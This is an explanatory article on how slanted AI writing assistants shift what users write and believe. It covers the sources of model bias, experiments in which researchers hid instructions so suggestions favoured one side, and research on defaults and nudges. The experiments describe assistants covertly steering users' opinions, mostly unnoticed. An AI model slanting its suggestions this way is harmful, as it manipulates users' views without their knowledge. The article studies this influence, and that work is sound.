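# How AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions, and which defaults can be justified

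## What latent persuasion means

An AI writing assistant uses a language model to suggest, draft or rewrite a person's text. Some assistants show a few grey words at the cursor, called an inline suggestion, which the writer can accept with a key or ignore. Others draft a whole email from a one-line request or rework a finished paragraph. Research on predictive text long concentrated on typing speed. More recently, researchers have tested whether an assistant that offers some opinions more readily than others changes what its users write and what they think afterwards. They call this kind of influence latent persuasion, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

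A writer starting an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal types "In my view," and pauses. The AI assistant suggests the rest of the sentence, which says that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This example comes from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reports on experiments that Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, and colleagues published in March 2026. The suggestion is fluent and relevant, and many opponents of the death penalty would make the same argument, but the writer has not yet taken a side. A sentence about deterrence or justice for victims could follow "In my view" just as well. The assistant argued for abolition because the researchers had instructed it to.

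Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually at random from the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same opening can therefore lead to different sentences, so a slant shows up as a frequency. Of a hundred completions of "In my view, the death penalty", for example, seventy might take one side and thirty the other. When researchers speak of a model's opinion, they mean this kind of tendency in its output, whether or not the model believes anything.

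### Where a model's opinions come from

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which is more likely to express views that are common in the text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three openly documented model families and sorted the documents by political leaning. Most documents had no leaning, but among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.7 and 6.3. The researchers then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the models' stances and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Eight issues allow only a coarse comparison, and the correlation was not statistically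 significant for one of the three families. The result is also only an association, because the researchers did not change the data to see whether the models changed with it.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment on a different subject. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 of these documents, the altered model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. Such material can enter training data without any developer intending it. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one open training corpus to state-coordinated media.

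After pretraining, companies train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Part of this post-training uses example answers. Another part uses ratings, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both the raters' tastes and the company's guidelines can influence these judgments. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions by describing invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asking which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven models had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most, from roughly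 even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. But none of the other three Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China, and with only seven models, six shifts in the expected direction could arise by chance.

Ceron and colleagues found that the political direction was already present in most base models and that post-training mainly strengthened it, whereas Bladon and Bent attribute the slant to post-training. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference in subject, since views on childcare and taxation need not arise in the same way as views on China and France. Part of it surely comes from measurement. A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so it can appear neutral on a multiple-choice test even when it has a lean that would appear in other kinds of text. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

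Two later papers suggest that pretraining and later training both contribute. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes base models, in its review of earlier work, as often fairly neutral and instruction-trained ones as further to the left, but notes that political orientations already exist in the pretraining data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that what it classes as deep bias stayed near its pretrained level, while total bias grew with each later stage of training, from 35.8% to 51.5% on the paper's measure.

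The operator of a product can also slant a model without training it, by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Their participants wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a participant paused for three quarters of a second, the editor sent the text to the model, preceded by a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or, for other participants, bad). The server removed the instruction before the suggestion appeared.

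In early trials, one hidden instruction was not enough. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model's continuations supported the writer's position. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its suggestions when the writer had already begun the sentence. Evidently the writer's own words also influence the suggestion, and the assistant can slant it most when the writer has committed to little, as after "In my view,".

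### Influence without a persuader

Jakesch and colleagues introduced the term latent persuasion for cases where language models persuade their users by producing some views more often than others. They contrast it with ordinary persuasion, in which somebody wants an audience to believe something and composes and delivers a message for that purpose. Opponents can find a campaign advertisement, for example, attribute it and answer it. A writing assistant may favor a view that nobody chose. There is also no single message to answer, because each suggestion continues what one particular person was writing. The slant exists only across many suggestions, and an individual writer sees a handful. Jakesch and colleagues point out that even a system's developers may be unaware of it.

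The idea of latent persuasion extends research on defaults, which shows that people often take the option that requires the least effort. A writing assistant makes some opinions easier to express than others.

Latent persuasion can be deliberate, because the term is defined by how the influence reaches the writer, regardless of motive. An operator who chose the slant on purpose, as the researchers did, would influence the writer in the same way.

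Chatbots that argue with their users are a different case. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) describe experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with models explicitly instructed to persuade them.

### The text, the writer and the reader

Three things can shift when somebody writes with a slanted assistant, and a study that measures one of them has not measured the others.

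An assistant's suggestions can shift a text's expressed opinion, which is the opinion it conveys as judged by readers or a classifier. If the writer of the death penalty essay accepts the sentence about the Eighth Amendment, the essay now argues for abolition, whatever the writer believes. To measure expressed opinion, Jakesch and colleagues split the posts into sentences and had 500 people mark the sentences as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither.

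An assistant can shift a writer's held attitude, which is the opinion they report when asked separately from the text, usually in a survey after the writing task. This attitude need not change with the text. A person in a hurry may accept a sentence they disagree with and still disagree with it afterwards. Conversely, according to Science News, participants in the 2026 experiments moved towards the assistant's position even when they had accepted none of its suggestions.

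An assisted essay could also persuade its readers, who see the argument under a person's name and have no reason to think of a language model. To find out whether readers change their minds, researchers would have to show assisted and unassisted texts to different people and ask for their views afterwards. The judges in the 2023 experiment only labelled the sentences, and nobody asked whether the sentences had convinced them.

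### How researchers measure a shift

Someone who writes an essay against social media with a slanted assistant might have written it anyway, so measuring the assistant's influence requires a control group that does the same task without it. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned 507 participants to write without an assistant, 508 to write with one that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that opposed it. The control group was mildly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Any effect of the assistant would appear as a difference from that baseline.

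The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just declared a position tend to stick to it. The comparison therefore depends on the groups having been alike at the start, which random assignment makes likely in groups of this size. Using two opposite slants helps separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having an assistant at all. If merely having an assistant changed people's opinions, both assisted groups should shift in the same direction.

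To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size. The usual one, written d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the 2023 experiment the scale for expressed opinion ran from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). The assisted groups' posts lay on average about 0.29 points from the control group's, each towards its assistant's side, and the standard deviation was 0.58:

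d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average member of the treated group ahead of about 69% of the control group. With no effect the figure would be 50%, and with a d of 0.2 it would be about 58%. Jakesch and colleagues call 0.5 large, but by a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels are a poor guide to importance, because a small shift in many people can matter more than a large shift in a few.

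Results can also be misleading if participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is known as a demand effect. Someone who suspects the study is about whether the assistant changes minds might report a changed mind. Jakesch and colleagues tried to limit this by not placing the main attitude question directly after the writing task. They also asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. That makes a large demand effect unlikely, although the check relies on participants being candid.

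### How many people write this way

YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found in 2026 that 17% of Americans used AI to write at least weekly, up from 12% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share who never did so fell from 60% to 51%. In the 2025 survey, 76% of people aged 65 and over never used AI to write, compared with 43% of adults under 30. Among those who used AI to write, YouGov found that half used it to generate ideas and 48% to revise particular sentences or phrases, while 35% had it write parts of a document or message. In April 2026, 24% of respondents had used AI to draft or proofread something and 20% to write an email, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026). OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists writing among ChatGPT's leading uses worldwide, along with practical guidance and information-seeking.

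The tools are also reaching people who did not seek them out. On 10 November 2026 Google (2026) began extending "Help me write", a Gmail feature that drafts or refines emails, to all adult users of its Workspace office software, including those with school and work accounts. The feature is on by default, and users and administrators can switch it off. It drafts text only when the user asks, unlike inline suggestions, which appear without a request.

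Surveys probably undercount that second kind of assistance, since people who let software finish an occasional sentence may not think of it as using AI to write. The half of Americans who never write with AI still read what the others send them.

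## What experiments on defaults and nudges show

Latent persuasion extends research on defaults that is about twenty years older than the first experiments with slanted writing assistants, so researchers have had time to check the best-known results. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Setting one is a kind of nudge, as are reminders and calorie labels. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that alters choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Some of the early effects turned out to be much smaller than they first looked, for reasons that also matter when interpreting experiments with writing assistants.

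### Organ donation

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Some were asked to imagine that they had just moved to a state where nobody was a donor without signing up (opt-in). Others imagined moving to a state where everybody was a donor unless they declined (opt-out), and the rest had to choose with no default. In the opt-in version 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the opt-out version and 79% with no default. Since the last two results were similar, the opt-in rule seems to have left out people who would have agreed if they had been required to choose.

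Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four with opt-in rules, the share of people who had agreed to donate ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands, which had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register. In the seven with opt-out rules, between 86% (Sweden) and nearly 100% (Austria) counted as consenting. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) write in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that lecturers still show a chart of these figures when they teach the subject, and they think it helped persuade several countries to change their laws.

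But people who have never thought about organ donation count as consenting in Austria and as refusing in Denmark, so the chart reflects the rules at least as much as the people. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that actual donations were 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of about 16%. They adjusted for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, though countries differ in many other ways.

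One way to avoid that problem is to compare the same country before and after it changes its law. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. Their best estimate for the effect of the switch itself was a 1.7% fall, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. That range rules out an effect close to the size of the gap in consent rates, but not a small benefit. Only five of the 39 opt-out countries qualified for the analysis, mostly because the others had switched before reliable records began.

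*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared a partly different set of six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in rules. Deceased donation rose by 7% on average, which could easily be chance, and results varied a lot between countries, with donor numbers rising in Wales and Argentina but falling in England. Living donation, which the laws did not target, fell by 29%. In surveys and experiments, the researchers traced this fall to a belief that the opt-out rule had already solved the shortage. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants, so the 29% figure is somewhat uncertain even with a comparison group.

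Such a large change in consent does so little for donation because hospitals also need staff and equipment, and families usually have a say. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (2026) reports that Dutch families agreed to donation in at most 48% of cases a year under opt-in, then in 60% in 2021 and 56% in 2025 under opt-out. That looks like a real benefit, though a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show that the law caused it. In England, among potential donors whose registration status was known in 2025, 37% had signed up, about 3% had opted out, and the remaining 60% or so had recorded no decision. The law presumes that this last group consents, but their relatives may not know what they wanted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates* also raises this problem.

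### Pension saving

The other founding study, by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), examined an American company that had begun enrolling employees automatically in its 401(k), a workplace pension plan they were free to leave. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that employees were 50% more likely to participate when enrolment was the default. Most people enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution and investment, a combination that almost nobody had picked voluntarily. A default can therefore bring people into a plan but keep them at a lower contribution rate than they would have chosen. In a passage that Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes, Madrian and Shea warned that automatic enrolment might even lower total savings after a few years, compared with plans that made employees decide for themselves.

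Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked savings over a longer period. They studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Using the assumptions of the early research (first-year contributions, with 85% of people accepting the increases), they calculated that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% after they accounted for what happened later.

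Much of the early gap closed because employees outside the automatic schemes raised their contributions on their own. Across 21 plans, only 43% of people in the schemes accepted the first yearly increase, and 29% accepted the third. Some employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of the increases was higher in data from Vanguard, a large plan administrator. Using Vanguard's acceptance rates, the estimated gain was still at most 1.1% of income.

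A writing experiment that measures opinions only right after the task has the same weakness as a pension study that stops after a year. It can show that the assisted and control groups differ at that moment, but not whether the difference lasts. The control group might reach the same view a month later without help, or the assisted group might drop it the next time they talk to someone who disagrees.

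### The dispute over average size

In a meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues averaged the effects from 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out rules, covering 73,675 people, and gave more weight to the more precise results. The average effect of defaults was d = 0.68, which for yes-or-no choices means that making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, and chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation. In 46 comparisons, people were more likely to choose an option when it was the default, while ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect.

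Mertens and colleagues (2022) did the same for nudges of every kind, using 447 effects from 212 publications, and reported an average of d = 0.43. That average is subject to publication bias. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, and a small study can usually find one only when its measured effect is large, so the small studies that get published overstate the effect. Mertens and colleagues detected this bias but mostly left their averages uncorrected.

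Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with statistical models that estimate which results are missing. These are the averages (d) before and after their correction:

| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
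| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The findings are less damning for defaults than the paper's title suggests. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect of information nudges and of assistance nudges. For structure nudges, which include defaults, the evidence was inconclusive, with a plausible range for the average effect from 0.00 to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. This category also includes other nudges, so the corrected estimate of 0.12 is not for defaults alone.

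Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias in the default studies. Their test suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, perhaps because researchers no longer bother to publish more successes. But they used an older method and warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably do work on average, but the average effect could be quite different from 0.68.

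Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided the problem by collecting every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run, published or not. Across all 126 trials, which included more than 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or about 8%. In a sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or about 34%. They attribute the gap mainly to publication bias, made worse by small samples. A gain of 1.4 points is still worthwhile when the nudge costs no more than rewording a letter.

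More recent summaries mostly agree. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero after correction. Defaults did better in an analysis of 78 attempts to reduce meat-eating in food service, summarised in Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge*. Changing the default, which 12 of the attempts did, was the only type of intervention that worked.

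Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that an average over so many different interventions is meaningless, with or without a correction. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) makes a related point: effects vary with conditions that researchers barely understand. The objection is stronger still for writing assistants, because an average drawn from pension forms and lunch menus can't predict how inline suggestions affect an essay. The causes of default effects are a better guide, because we can ask whether each of them is present when somebody writes.

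### Three possible causes

Dinner and colleagues (2011) set out three reasons why people might stick with a default. First, keeping it takes less effort than switching. Second, it can act as an implied recommendation, because people assume that whoever set it thinks it is a good choice. Third, it can serve as a reference point. People may treat the default as something they already have, and giving something up tends to hurt more than gaining its equivalent pleases.

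Researchers separate these causes by holding one constant or varying it alone. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, respondents could change their answer with one mouse click, and the default still nearly doubled the share of donors. Physical effort can hardly explain that, though the effort of thinking about one's own death might. Outside the laboratory, effort can matter a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

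McKenzie and colleagues (2006) provided evidence that people commonly read a default as an implied recommendation. If so, a default should have less effect when people distrust its source, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a later experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues that found this. As evidence for the reference point, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which arbitrarily labelling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive. Dinner and colleagues also measured response times as a sign of effort, and recorded what people thought about while choosing as a sign of their reference point.

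Most default studies did not measure these causes. Jachimowicz and colleagues therefore had two trained coders read each study's design and rate how strongly it was likely to involve each cause. Designs that implied a recommendation had larger effects, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. Designs in which the default looked like the status quo had effects larger by a similar amount, though this result weakened under a stricter analysis. Effort made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied effort much and the coders agreed only moderately about effort, as they did about recommendation. The question remains unsettled, and *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) classifies defaults under effort from the outset.

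*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger effect on people who had little time to decide. With more time, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. This is consistent with people using defaults as a shortcut when they cannot think the question through, whether to save effort or to rely on somebody else's judgement.

### Is a suggestion a default?

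An inline suggestion becomes part of the text only if the writer accepts it, so it is opt-in and, strictly speaking, not a default.

A finished rewrite is much closer to an opt-out default. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to tidy up an angry complaint to a landlord and gets back a milder one. The tenant asked for a rewrite but didn't choose the milder view, which stays unless the tenant changes it, just as a default contribution rate does. If people rarely edit such drafts, what they send will keep almost all of the assistant's slant.

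An employee who ignores a pension form still ends up with a result, but a writer with an essay due has to either accept a suggested sentence or compose one. An inline suggestion can therefore be the easiest option without being the default, and a slanted assistant makes one side's sentences easier to write than the other's. With a rewrite, the draft is already there, so a writer who disagrees has to read closely enough to notice the change and then find better words.

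It is less clear whether writers take a suggestion as a recommendation. An employer who sets a contribution rate has visibly made a decision, but an assistant continues the writer's own sentence, so the writer may take the suggestion as a guess at what they meant to say. In that case, neither distrust of the software company nor a disclosure that the suggestions lean one way would offer much protection. If writers do treat suggestions as advice, disclosure ought to help. The reference point seems to matter mainly for rewrites, since writers lose little by rejecting grey text that was never part of their essay.

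The analogy with defaults fails here because writing suggestions can contain arguments. A default pension rate comes with no argument for saving, but the suggestion in the death penalty example gave a constitutional reason that might convince a writer who had not thought of it. In the 2026 experiments by Naaman and colleagues, participants' opinions shifted even when they had accepted none of the suggestions, so something about reading the suggestions must have influenced them. Research on defaults sheds little light on this effect because it mostly measures what people choose and seldom measures whether their beliefs change.

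Research on defaults helps predict who is easiest to sway. Johnson and Goldstein suspected that many people have no settled preference about organ donation until somebody asks. When Virginia required an answer, about 24% of the first million people said they were undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and speculate that people hold their consumer preferences less firmly. By the same reasoning, an assistant should have the most influence on writers who are in a hurry and have not made up their minds.

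The organ registers also show that an unchanged default reveals little about a person. Johnson and Goldstein pointed out that an opt-in rule can miss willing donors and an opt-out rule can enroll unwilling ones. A rewrite can similarly misrepresent a writer's opinions by dropping a view they hold or including one they don't. The recipient of the tenant's letter cannot tell whether the tenant chose to be conciliatory or just left the draft unchanged. To measure the effect of the default itself, researchers could show some writers a slanted sentence as grey text and give others the same sentence in a finished draft, then compare how often writers keep it and what they believe a month later.

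## Experiments with deliberately biased assistants

The first experiments with slanted suggestions concerned restaurants and hobbies, where few people have a position to defend. In 2018, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos tested a phone keyboard that suggested whole phrases to people writing restaurant reviews (*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*). Its language model predicted each word from the previous four and was trained on Yelp reviews. Because most online reviews are favourable, the researchers included equal numbers with each star rating, but the suggestions still leaned positive. Raters compared phrases suggested at the start of a sentence with the reviewer's own words, and judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases. The researchers suspected that this was because even one-star reviews contain pleasant phrases, such as a mention of the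 friend who recommended the place.

In the main experiment, 38 people each listed two places they had found better than average and two they had found worse, gave each a star rating, and then reviewed all four. The keyboard suggested the more positive of the likely phrases during two of the reviews and the more negative ones during the other two. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. This gap was about three-quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because the keyboard suggested more praise than complaint even when it favored negative phrases.

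Participants rated each restaurant again after writing about it. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.27 stars after they used the positive phrases and 0.10 after the negative ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slant had changed the reviews, but there was no clear sign that it had changed the reviewers' opinions. With only 38 people, a small change would have been hard to detect.

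Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, looked at subject matter instead of tone. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a home-sharing site, while GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had trained three versions of the model on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles, one to favour hobbies, one work and one hospitality. Participants did not know which version they had. The table gives the average number of words that 192 of them wrote on each topic, leaving out eight for whom the assistant produced no suggestions.

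| Words written about | Hobbies assistant | Work assistant | Hospitality assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote at least twice as much about work with the work assistant as with either of the others. Mentions of hospitality varied less, probably because anyone writing to potential guests will bring it up. The differences for hobbies and work remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of suggested words each person had accepted, so reading the suggestions may have been enough to steer people towards a topic. That adjustment is a bit shaky because participants chose how much to accept. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic also knew which assistant each participant had used, which could have influenced how they sorted borderline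 cases.

### Social media, for and against

Jakesch and colleagues applied the method to a public question, whether social media is good for society. They wanted a topic that was politically relevant but on which people were still willing to deliberate. They built a copy of a Reddit discussion page with a post about the question and asked participants to reply in at least five sentences. One group had an assistant that favoured social media, another had one that opposed it, and a control group wrote without an assistant. In the two assisted groups, a suggestion appeared in grey about a second and a half after the writer paused, letter by letter, as if somebody were typing. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion or keep typing.

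Judges then labelled the sentences. The odds that a sentence argued for social media were 2.04 times as high with the favourable assistant as in the control group, and the odds that a sentence argued against it were 2.0 times as high with the critical assistant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling them does not double the percentage. Applied to the control group's figures, these increases would raise the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44% and the share of critical ones from 38% to about 55%.

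After the task, participants answered the survey question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The shifts in held attitude were d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for the opinions expressed in the posts. Measurement noise may explain some of that gap, because one survey question is noisier than five or more rated sentences, and noise lowers d. Still, participants seem to have expressed more of the assistant's view in their posts than they came to hold.

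Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who shared the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. More than half of this second group called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 20% of them thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who already agreed with it.

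These figures probably overstate how unaware participants were of the bias. The survey item asked about two qualities at once, so a participant who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no good way to answer. The researchers also had to identify who initially agreed with the assistant by asking participants at the end what they had believed at the start. The assistant had slightly influenced those answers, by 0.14 standard deviations.

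### Haste, payment and the strength of the slant

Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and accepting suggestions was the quickest way to fill five sentences. Even so, the keystroke records suggest that most participants did not simply accept whatever appeared. They wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and another 25% jointly with the assistant, usually by starting a sentence and letting the assistant finish it. The assistant wrote 11.5% on its own. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post.

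The effect was larger among people who wrote quickly. On the scale from −1 to 1, the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38 points. For those who took four to six minutes, the difference was 0.20 (d = 0.34). Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the shift but cannot explain all of it. That seems right, although we can't tell from this comparison whether hurrying makes people easier to sway. Nobody assigned participants to write quickly, and accepting suggestions saves time, so heavy users of the assistant would end up among the fast writers anyway. The slow writers also had little at stake because they were replying to a mock discussion, and people may guard their opinions more carefully in, for example, a letter to their employer.

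The 2023 experiment had no group with a balanced assistant, so it did not directly measure what an assistant does when it has no slant. The two opposite slants allow a rough estimate. Suppose that merely having an assistant moves everybody's attitude by an amount *a* in favour of social media, and that each slant adds a push *s* towards its own side. The group with the favourable assistant then moves by *s* + *a* and the group with the critical one by *s* − *a*:

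s + a = 0.22 and s − a = 0.19, so s ≈ 0.205 and a ≈ 0.015

If the slants were equally strong, almost none of the average shift came from simply having an assistant. A balanced assistant might still change opinions without moving the average, for example by making enthusiasts more critical and critics more enthusiastic.

The slant was also much stronger than most people are likely to encounter. Jakesch and colleagues chose it to test what such a system could do. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar assistant as an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to observe. It adds that apparently neutral models have political leanings too, and that any assistant has to offer some arguments and omit others. These are good reasons to use a strong slant when studying how influence works, but they don't help much in estimating how large the influence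 is outside the laboratory.

In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side and 8% were balanced. At most 6% took the other side, so the intended side led by at least 80 percentage points. An assistant whose suggestions split 60 to 40 has a lead of 20 points. If influence shrank in proportion, that assistant would shift attitudes by about d = 0.05, but the experiment tested only one strength of slant, so it can't show whether influence does shrink that way. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that their participants used the assistant once, whereas people use real ones for months.

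### Standardised testing and four political questions

In March 2026 an overlapping team published two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). The death penalty example comes from these experiments. The researchers preregistered both, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out whichever result looks best afterwards.

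*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 1,485 people to write a short essay about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote alone. Another group wrote with suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour standardised tests. The rest read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with questions about unrelated topics to make the purpose harder to guess.

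People who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation of a little over one point, which would make this a d of roughly 0.4, about twice the shift in attitudes towards social media. People may have less settled views on standardised testing than on social media, or GPT-3.5 may have written better arguments than its predecessor, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

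The AI's arguments had a smaller effect when people read them as a list than when they wrote with the assistant, so reading new information cannot be the whole explanation. In a different setting, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations were more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Unlike a list, an assistant offers its suggestions one at a time, when the writer is looking for something to say, and each continues the writer's own sentence. A list also looks like a case for one side, which may put readers on their guard. Researchers would have to vary these differences separately to find out which of them matters.

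According to Dolan, about 30% of the people with the assistant shifted without accepting any of the suggested words. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes the same pattern across the topics of both experiments. Because these people chose to reject the suggestions, random assignment doesn't guarantee that they resemble the control group. But the most likely bias would hide the effect. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from its position than average. They still ended up closer to it than the control group, which suggests that exposure alone has some influence. Writers can also reject a suggestion's wording but make the same point in their own way.

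In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved without relying on anyone's memory. The long gap also made participants less likely to feel bound by their first answer. Attitudes shifted towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group, so news events or answering the same question twice are unlikely to have caused the change. A general shift among writers towards liberal or conservative views can't explain the result either, because the direction of the slant varied by topic.

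As in 2023, most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Participants whom the researchers had warned about the slant shifted their opinions as much as the others. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the attitudes participants expressed in their essays and their survey answers both converged on the AI's position.

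A demand effect, in which participants adjust their answers to please the experimenter, remains possible. The unrelated survey questions make it less likely, as does the fact that most participants noticed no slant and so probably didn't know which answer the experimenter had in mind. As in 2023, this assumes that participants answered candidly.

### Results from other teams

The 2023 and 2026 results on political attitudes are not fully independent, because four of the 2023 paper's five authors also worked on the 2026 paper. *Reactive Writers* has several of the same authors, and it cannot serve as a replication of the 2023 findings. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 new participants for it, but their statistical analysis uses the records of 1,291 of the original 1,506 writing sessions.

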